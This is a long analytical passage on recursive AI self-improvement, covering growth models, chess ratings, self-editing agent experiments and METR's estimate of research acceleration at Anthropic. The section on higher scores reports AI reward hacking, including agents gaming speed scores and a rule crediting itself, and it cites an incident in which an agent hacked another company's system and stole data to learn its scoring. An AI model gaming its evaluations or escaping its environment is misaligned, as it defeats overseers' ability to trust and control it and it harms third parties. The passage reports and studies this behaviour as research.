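AI research contains improvement loops of very different lengths. According to Ord, redesigning a scaffold can take seconds and improving a model's pretraining takes months, while replacing the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the whole. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of useful changes soon if the underlying model stays the same. To keep improving, it has to wait for a better model to be trained.

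Eth and Davidson expect training to get faster as algorithms improve. A developer can use a more efficient algorithm to shorten a training run, to train a stronger model in the same time, or to do some of each. If the developer splits the gains evenly, each doubling of training efficiency cuts the length of a run to about 71 percent of what it was. After ten doublings, a three-month run would take about three days. Ord expects such reductions to stop at some minimum. Even if runs were very short, the developer would still have to prepare data, run experiments and test the result.

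If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, but it can still grow very fast. Suppose each round doubles a system's ability, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a floor of one month. Without the floor, ability would become infinite after two years. With it, ability grows 32-fold in two years and about 130,000-fold in three. If the floor is three months, about the length of a large training run, ability grows only 16-fold in two years and 256-fold in three.

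Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. At first, human researchers drive steady exponential progress. As AI systems take over more of the work, they shorten the generation time and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time can't fall further, growth becomes a steady exponential again, at a much higher rate. Eventually ability approaches some limit and levels off. In this account, each improvement makes the next come sooner only during the second phase, but that phase could last long enough to change the world.

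A company's recent growth figures are therefore a poor guide to its future growth. The monthly growth rate of some measure of ability could rise by 10 percentage points every month forever without producing a vertical asymptote, so growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent in three successive months wouldn't show that one was near. A few months of slow growth wouldn't rule out a later explosion either. Because generation time matters so much to how an explosion would unfold, Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report theirs, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

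Progress can also be hard to manage without accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup then stayed constant, society would have to cope with ten years of progress every year.

### Straight lines in chess

The best-known evidence skeptics cite for diminishing returns comes from chess. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings rose in almost a straight line, even though computing power and algorithm quality both grew exponentially.

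Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential gains in a machine's intelligence led to only linear gains in its skill at design. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and over a time *T* intelligence would grow roughly as *T* × log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten, who had studied the theory of how much more a computer can do with more resources, found it very plausible that machine design works this way.

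Some readers replied that the straight line comes from the way chess players measure skill. Elo ratings, the usual measure, are logarithmic. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should score 64 percent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. The chess programs gained about 50 points a year, which doubled their odds against a fixed opponent roughly every two and a half years. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess has been linear or exponential.

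In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the mathematics but argued that Elo is still the natural scale. Arpad Elo designed it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation uses it to group players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Felten also expected progress to level off soon on either scale, because the best programs were getting close to perfect play.

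The Chess Federation's choice of scale is convenient for ranking people, but it is weak evidence about how skill at designing AI grows. Felten's own formula shows how much the apparent rate of improvement depends on the scale. If intelligence measured on something like the Elo scale grows as *T* × log *T*, barely faster than a straight line, then the corresponding odds of winning grow roughly as *T* to the power of *T*, faster than any exponential.

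One solution is to measure an improvement by how much it helps with the next one, which is what *r* is meant to do. Epoch's analysis of Stockfish comes close to this by converting rating points into savings in computing time, so it doesn't matter that the ratings form a straight line. Its estimate of 0.83 still points weakly toward a fizzle. Chess therefore gives Felten's conclusion some support, but for a different reason than the one in the original post.

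Changing to a logarithmic scale can't create or remove a vertical asymptote, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Some other changes of scale can do so. For example, if an AI system makes mistakes less and less often until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, while its share of correct answers only rises to 100 percent. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ord warns that it could similarly become infinite if a model mastered every kind of task in METR's tests, even if the model still couldn't learn on the job.

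## What happens when AI systems are set to improve themselves?

Nearly all the evidence behind estimates of *r* comes from the work of human researchers. Some groups now set AI systems to improve themselves and measure the results. Their experiments are small, lasting from a few hours to a couple of weeks. Most repeat the same loop, in which the system proposes a change, a program runs the changed version on test tasks, and the change stays if the score goes up.

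The idea is much older than language models. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat at Stanford built EURISKO, a program made of rules of thumb that could rewrite its own rules. Lenat used it to design fleets for a space-war game and won the national tournament two years running. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a far more cautious design, the Gödel machine. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains, it could rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. It never became practical because such proofs are almost never available. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which might help one coding agent but confuse another. Current systems therefore try a change and see whether it works.

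A rising score alone doesn't show that the improvement is recursive. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) distinguishes systems that improve themselves from systems in which one agent improves another, and expresses the hope that gains in coding will help with later rounds and compound. Researchers can test for recursive improvement by running the loop twice, once with each improved system making the next change and once with the original system making every change. If the first run reaches a higher score, the improved systems have become better at making improvements as well as at the task.

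### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest to passing this test. It started with one coding agent, a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) in a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent studied the logs of its test results, chose a feature to add, and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

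After about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20 percent for the starting agent. The useful changes were ordinary engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the loop and repeated everything on Polyglot, a test covering several programming languages.

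| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full loop | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Only the best agent so far makes changes | 39.7% | 30% |
| Only the newest agent makes changes | 23% | 14% |

When the original agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full loop, so most of the gain needed no recursion. The other 11 points suggest that the later agents were better at making improvements. The share of new agents that could still edit code also suggests this, since it was 51.3 percent in the full loop and 32.5 percent when the original agent made the changes.

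This is moderately good evidence of recursive gain, under conditions that favored it. The test tasks and the self-improvement were both coding work, so progress at one was likely to help with the other. People also designed the archive and the rule for picking agents from it, which the agents couldn't change. Three runs of the full loop on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably doesn't explain the ten-point lead there.

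AIDE², built by Weco AI, applies the loop to agents that do AI research. Each agent receives some code, a number to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day run without human help, in which the loop proposed 99 rewrites of the agent's scaffold and accepted seven. The agent's grade on data it never saw rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749.

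The final agent kept several approaches going at once, while the original had mostly refined its current best solution. It also replaced the full history of past attempts with a short summary, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two benchmarks. The shorter prompts allowed more attempts on the same budget.

Noise alone could explain much of the apparent progress in the seven accepted rewrites. Even if the rewrites made no difference and the grades varied only by chance, a series of 100 graded agents would set about four new records after the first, on average. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Four outside benchmarks, which had no influence on which rewrites the loop kept, provide stronger evidence of improvement. The final agent beat the starting agent on all of them and matched or beat Weco's commercial agent. One of the benchmarks was weather forecasting, which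 the selection tasks didn't cover.

The eight-day run didn't test for recursive gain, because Weco's commercial agent wrote all 99 rewrites and none of the improved agents helped improve the next one. The comparison with two years of human work also makes the loop look somewhat better than it should, because those two years produced the agent that ran it.

Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate test for recursive gain, which they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the loop for three runs of 50 steps, and Weco's commercial agent in charge for another three. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the commercial one. The improved agent neared its final grade in about 20 steps and the commercial one in about 40, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion, and more runs would have been too expensive.

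Other designs try to select for the ability to improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its "metaproductivity", or how well its descendants do, since a mediocre coder might still produce excellent successors. In another system, Hyperagents, the agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces new versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine had left part of that procedure fixed.

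### Models that edit their own weights

A model's weights are harder to read than a scaffold's code because they are billions of unlabeled numbers. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, nevertheless got an open model with 27 billion weights to edit itself. They gave it access to its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python session, and blocked every form of training. The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8 percent.

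The model improved largely because it finished more of its answers. On one problem, the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and after that fewer answers ran out of tokens. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, 96 percent of the answers that the unedited model finished were correct, so the edit may have done little for its mathematical reasoning.

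Smaller models from the same family did badly. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their weights, and their edited versions solved nothing. The 4-billion model later withdrew its edits, but the 9-billion one submitted a version whose accuracy on unseen problems was zero, down from 47.5 percent. The 27-billion model measured how its internal activity differed between answers that finished and answers that didn't, and based an edit on that difference. This fits Loosemore's claim that a system must understand its own design before it can improve it. But each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, so the results are weak evidence of how large a model has to be to improve itself.

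Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could repair damage. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model, which then solved none of the test problems. The undamaged model correctly identified the faulty matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. After these changes, the copy solved 33 percent of the problems, compared with 58.5 percent for the original. When the researchers applied only the change to the faulty matrix, the copy solved 55 percent, so the unnecessary changes had lowered the score by 22 percentage points.

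Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights. The original model therefore wrote every edit, and the sessions were separate attempts rather than rounds of recursive improvement.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, let the edited model write the next edit, using a newer model with 27 billion weights. In each of five generations, eight sessions each produced a candidate edit, and they kept the best one if it raised the score on 500 hidden problems. The gains were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. On a separate set of 500 problems, accuracy rose by 1.45 points in total, or about seven more correct answers. They ran no comparison in which the original model wrote all the edits, so the experiment can't show whether editing made the model a better editor.

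### Improving training code and chips

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on programs outside the model, including some used to build the model's successors. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. Language models then propose changes, and the best programs go into a database that supplies examples for the next proposals. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied the system to more than 50 open mathematical problems and beat the best known result on about a fifth of them.

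AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the calculation became 23 percent faster and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. That saves less than a day on a three-month training run, and it would take 69 such savings to halve the training time. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs is part of the company's next generation of AI chips.

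Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better with stronger underlying models, so this loop does close. But each cycle requires a new training run or a new generation of chips. Nobody has reported how much AlphaEvolve's own discoveries improved its ability to find further improvements. The saving was 1 percent, so the effect was probably too small to measure.

### Higher scores without improvement

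EURISKO produced an early example of a score that rose for the wrong reason. Whenever the program found something valuable, one of its rules added its own name to the list of discoverers, so the rule received a nearly perfect rating without discovering anything itself.

Researchers call this reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues measured it by asking agents to write faster versions of small pieces of code that run on AI chips. The agents saw only how fast each piece ran by itself. The researchers then put the code into real training programs to see how much of the speedup remained. The starting agent hacked the reward in 55 percent of cases, the final agent in 32 percent and the commercial agent in 39 percent. The final agent's improvement over the starting one is encouraging, because nobody had selected for honest work. But there were only 38 cases, so the final agent hacked the reward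 in only about three fewer cases than the commercial one.

Separating the scores an agent can see from the ones that decide whether it is kept makes cheating harder, as long as the separation holds. During the AIDE² run, an agent noticed that a single failed test made one scoring script crash on every test, and added a patch to prevent this. The patch was a legitimate repair, but an agent that can change how a scoring script behaves might also be able to inflate its own score.

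More capable agents may also try to find out how they are scored. Der Spiegel (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent got onto the internet, hacked into another AI company's system and stole data. METR's investigation in August 2026 found that the agents involved seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scored.

A score can also rise through luck, without any cheating. When a loop tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, that score usually reflects luck as well as quality. In Zhang and Li's experiment, the gain was 2.50 points on the hidden problems used to decide which edits to keep, but only 1.45 on problems that played no part in the choice. Selection scores therefore tend to overstate progress, and a loop that relies on them may build its next change on one that did nothing.

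### The cost of checking

Testing each change more thoroughly could help, but testing already accounts for most of the cost. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared six ways of running an agent on a series of software tasks, using two language models with fixed weights. One involved no learning, and another, ReasoningBank, saved lessons from earlier tasks. Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI proposed changes to the agent's scaffold or skills and reran completed tasks to check them. The simplest learning method kept a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, which the model revised after failures without testing whether the revision helped.

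| Method | Average accuracy | Total tokens (billions) | Share of improvement cost spent on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 0.93 | – |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6% | 1.00 | None |
| Single note | 59.2% | 0.95 | None |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2.55 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3.04 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 55.0% | 2.73 | 93.6% |

The three methods that checked their changes always used more tokens on improvement than on the tasks. In one setting, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens just to retest existing skills, compared with 182 million to do all 89 tasks. The single note did at least as well as each of the three in every setting, while using 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens on average.

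The gaps in accuracy are small, and the short series of tasks put methods that use many tokens to find improvements at a disadvantage. A company can use an improvement on far more tasks. On those 89 tasks, Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens and the agent with the note used 214 million, but Meta-Harness had used another 578 million to find its improvements. If it then stopped searching and kept saving as much on each task, its total token use would fall below the other agent's after about 1,700 tasks. A busy coding agent could do that many quickly, so the result is mainly evidence against searching for improvements all the time.

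Changes that take longer to test would cost far more to check. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible for AlphaEvolve to use about 100 hours of computing per candidate, and they save money by dropping candidates that do poorly on easy tests. AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that need experiments by hand.

### Why the gains level off

Small improvements are harder to detect than large ones. Suppose two agents each solve about half of their tasks. To tell a real 10-point difference from chance with reasonable confidence, a researcher needs to test each agent on about 200 tasks, and for a 1-point difference, about 20,000. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces these numbers, but an improvement one tenth the size still takes about a hundred times as many tasks to detect. As a self-improvement loop runs out of large improvements, it must test each change on many more tasks or accept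 more changes that only look useful.

Keeping only changes that raise the score can also stop a loop early. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent descended from two versions that had scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues let only the best agent so far make changes, the score on SWE-bench was ten points lower. Keeping an archive of weaker versions helps avoid such dead ends, but each extra branch also needs testing.

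Self-improvement is also limited by the part of the system that the loop can't change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², that part was the model's weights. Some scaffold changes make up for the weaknesses of one model. Using the model o3-mini, the agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed for Polyglot more than doubled the starting agent's score, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full test. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both scaffolds, the starting one scored 35.6 percent and the improved one 36.8, so the better model had made nearly all of the loop's work on that test unnecessary. The gains lasted on SWE-bench, where the improved scaffold solved 59.5 percent of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the starting one solved 19 percent.

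## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The self-improvement loops in those experiments ran for days on small budgets, with little human help. Inside AI companies, people still direct the research and use AI systems throughout the working day. Employees and outside evaluators have estimated the resulting speedup at anywhere from 1.1 to 12 times. Much of the spread arises because some estimates measure the time AI saves on a task, others how much a researcher gets done in total, and others the pace at which a company's models improve.

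### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast and helps with nothing else. A researcher who spends half the day coding still has to read, think and attend meetings at the old speed. Research also depends on experiments, which need compute. And each new model is better partly because the company trained it with more compute, which researchers don't provide by working faster.

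The table shows how a speedup in coding carries through these stages. It assumes that coding and a researcher's other work matter equally, that labor and experiment compute matter equally, and that the elasticity of substitution is 1 in both cases. It also assumes that half of past progress came from better software and half from more training compute.

| Speed of coding | Researcher's output | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall AI progress |
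|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

Each of the first two steps reduces the speedup to its square root. The last step averages the faster software progress with training compute that keeps growing at its old rate. On these assumptions, AI has to make coding almost a hundred times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. If AI speeds up everything a researcher does, a speedup of about nine times is enough.

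Speedups on single tasks can be even larger, but they are an even weaker guide to the overall pace of research. Anthropic tests each new model by having it try to make some training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The test code presumably leaves far more room for improvement than code that engineers have already optimized. When AlphaEvolve sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the whole training run became only 1 percent shorter.

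### Asking the people who use it

Asking researchers is the simplest way to estimate their total gain from AI, but people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In early 2025, METR studied a group of open-source developers, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI on. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent.

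The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers in that study used models from early 2025, and some had little experience with them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data on how AI speeds developers up. But according to Kwa, METR could no longer run a randomized trial to measure the gain, because developers so strongly preferred using AI. Their reluctance to work without it suggests that AI helps them a good deal, but it also means that nobody has a comparison group like the one that revealed the error in 2025.

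Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI at work. Kwa puts their average self-reported gain at around twofold. Developers in the 2025 trial had overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey participants overestimated by the same factor, their real gain was about 1.3-fold, though more practice may have made them better judges.

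Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In March 2026, their median estimate was that AI had increased their output fourfold. According to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, this would literally mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could work four hours in every hour, at full productivity and without burning out. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely.

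METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the employee survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

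In informal Slack polls, the company's employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. By October 2026, the average answer had risen to about 12 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of the code. The amount per person was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

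Kwa tried to work out how large the real gain was. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and the elasticity between coding and other work is 1, then eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research output. Nobody knows the elasticity, but it turns out to matter very little:

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Code written per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher's output |
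|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If other work is a bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much code requires a very large increase in output per hour of coding. That leaves them much more time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a smaller increase in output per hour explains the same eightfold increase in code. The two effects almost cancel out.

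The estimate is more sensitive to the value of the extra code. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code the most, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's figure to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer programs, and developers in the 2025 trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the middle of that range, then the company produces only 4.4 times as much code as before after discounting the extra length, and a researcher's output is about twice what it was.

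Kwa doubts that longer programs explain much more than that. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times within two quarters. To account for that increase, newer models would have to write much longer code for the same task than their immediate predecessors did. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make researchers at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive.

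Some colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush thinks a doubling is plausible for a single researcher but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one measure. He calculates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as human code and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than eight. Under Kwa's simplest formula, this would raise a researcher's output by only about 60 percent. Kwa gives examples of low-value code from METR's own work, including a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have programmed by hand. Rush's objection is strong because the eightfold figure counts every line equally, and only Anthropic has the data to determine how many lines mattered.

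Even Kwa's higher estimate of researchers' gain, 2.83, implies that research is only 1.77 times as fast. Kwa calculates the speedup with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the researchers' gain to the power of 0.55. Doubling the pace of research would take a gain of 3.5. Kwa's result is compatible with what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview in April 2026, that the company's progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI.

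### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly by examining Anthropic's research from inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the study. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself.

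The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Basis | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
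| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The interval around that figure makes the estimate look firmer than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the benchmark analysis could reasonably conclude that progress had barely accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled.

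METR's judgment also rests on evidence that it could not publish. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that there were redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says it redacted this material because it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

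Readers therefore have to trust METR, which had some reasons to be lenient. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions could jeopardize its future access to companies. One team member had also discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and might have gained from seeming to progress quickly.

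But METR's staff do not appear to have hoped for or expected this result. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's public estimates were also lower than METR's.

### The August risk report

Anthropic had published one of those estimates in its August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to July 15. The company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, explains that the company was less confident because its models scored too close to the maximum on its best tests for those tests to show further progress.

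METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators in that version implied a speedup of 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR said the public version understated the acceleration overall.

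The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. To meet the threshold, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and it must be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than, say, more compute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

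METR's main interval alone runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public wording was true of its central estimate, but it gave readers the impression of a clearer gap than the company saw in private.

### Other explanations for the speedup

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Under the main estimate of 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

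More compute is the most obvious alternative explanation. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump in scores that came with Mythos Preview, considers whether Anthropic simply trained an unusually large model. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier above the company's Opus models. If so, progress would slow again when training compute returned to its usual trend. But the analysis also estimates that Mythos used roughly as much compute as the long-term trend predicts. METR, which saw the internal figures, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This is probably METR's firmest conclusion about causes, because compute is easier to measure than ideas.

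One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic was already hiring before October 2025, so hiring can explain a faster pace only if the research staff began to grow faster or to include much better people. New employees also get in each other's way. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped Anthropic up this much. Another researcher described a change that hiring alone would not produce: people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and with AI they now try many more.

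Better training methods could also have raised the pace without any help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) attributed an industry-wide acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it claims that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Readers can't see its reasons for that claim.

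The acceleration may also be partly an artifact of the benchmarks. A company can tune its models to the tests it uses, which would raise their scores more than their usefulness. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case some of the recent rise is only the scores catching up with the models' abilities. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

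Unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single leap and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. But the newer internal models also lie above the old trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9.

Those scores still come from well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Developers can train models directly on such tasks with reinforcement learning, so models may improve faster at them than at work that is hard to grade, such as deciding which experiment to run next. METR is uncertain how far the speedup extends to such work.

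### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so Cotra estimates that software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, assuming software supplied between half and two thirds of earlier progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the speedup in labor is the square of that range, or four to nine times.

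Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A tenfold speedup would be as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Having ten times as many researchers would not have the same effect, because they would duplicate each other's efforts.

Cotra finds it striking that employees' reports of a twelvefold gain agree with this. The agreement is weak support because the developers in 2025 judged their own speed so badly. The result also depends heavily on which of METR's figures is used. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speedup, the same method, before the adjustment for harder ideas, gives a labor speedup of roughly four to six times. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, it gives 2.2 to 2.7 times. The lower range includes Kwa's estimate of 2.5, but Kwa was describing the second quarter of 2026 and counted only help with code.

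Sustaining a doubled pace requires increasing help from AI, because the easy ideas run out while the human workforce grows about as slowly as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year. For now, AI mostly helps people who are doing the research themselves. METR reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

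## Can one system become competent in many fields at once?

AI systems that speed up AI research have shown skill in one field. The last premise of the argument for rapid competence is that the gains also reach medicine, law, engineering and many other fields. A developer could achieve this by training one system in every field, which takes data and effort for each one. Skill could also transfer from one field to another, in which case the system could improve in many fields at once.

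### One method, three networks

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by the same kind of self-play, on thousands of specialized chips. It passed the strongest chess program of the time after about four hours of training, the strongest shogi program after about two hours, and the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol after about 30 hours.

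However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network had no way to represent a Go position, so it could not apply anything it had learned about chess to Go. Although the training method was general, each trained network could play only one game, like earlier chess programs. Reaching competence in a thousand fields this way would take a thousand training runs, each with a good simulator, and very few fields have one.

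### How one model comes to cover many fields

Language models get most of their breadth from pretraining. A model uses the same weights to predict the next word of a court ruling, a chemistry paper and a repair manual, so it has to learn grammar, arithmetic and what makes an argument coherent only once. Text also gives most fields a common format, which AlphaZero's three board games lacked.

Some of the benefit of training on one kind of text carries over to others. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared models pretrained with and without computer code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent and knowledge of the world by up to 4.2 percent, in relative terms. It helped programming far more, making the models up to 12 times better at it.

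Reinforcement learning can add breadth too, because some of the skills it strengthens apply across subjects. A model that practices on math problems gets better at splitting a problem into steps, noticing a contradiction and going back to fix it. Those skills also help with diagnosing an illness or checking a contract. The model still needs medical and legal facts for these tasks, but it has already learned many of them in pretraining.

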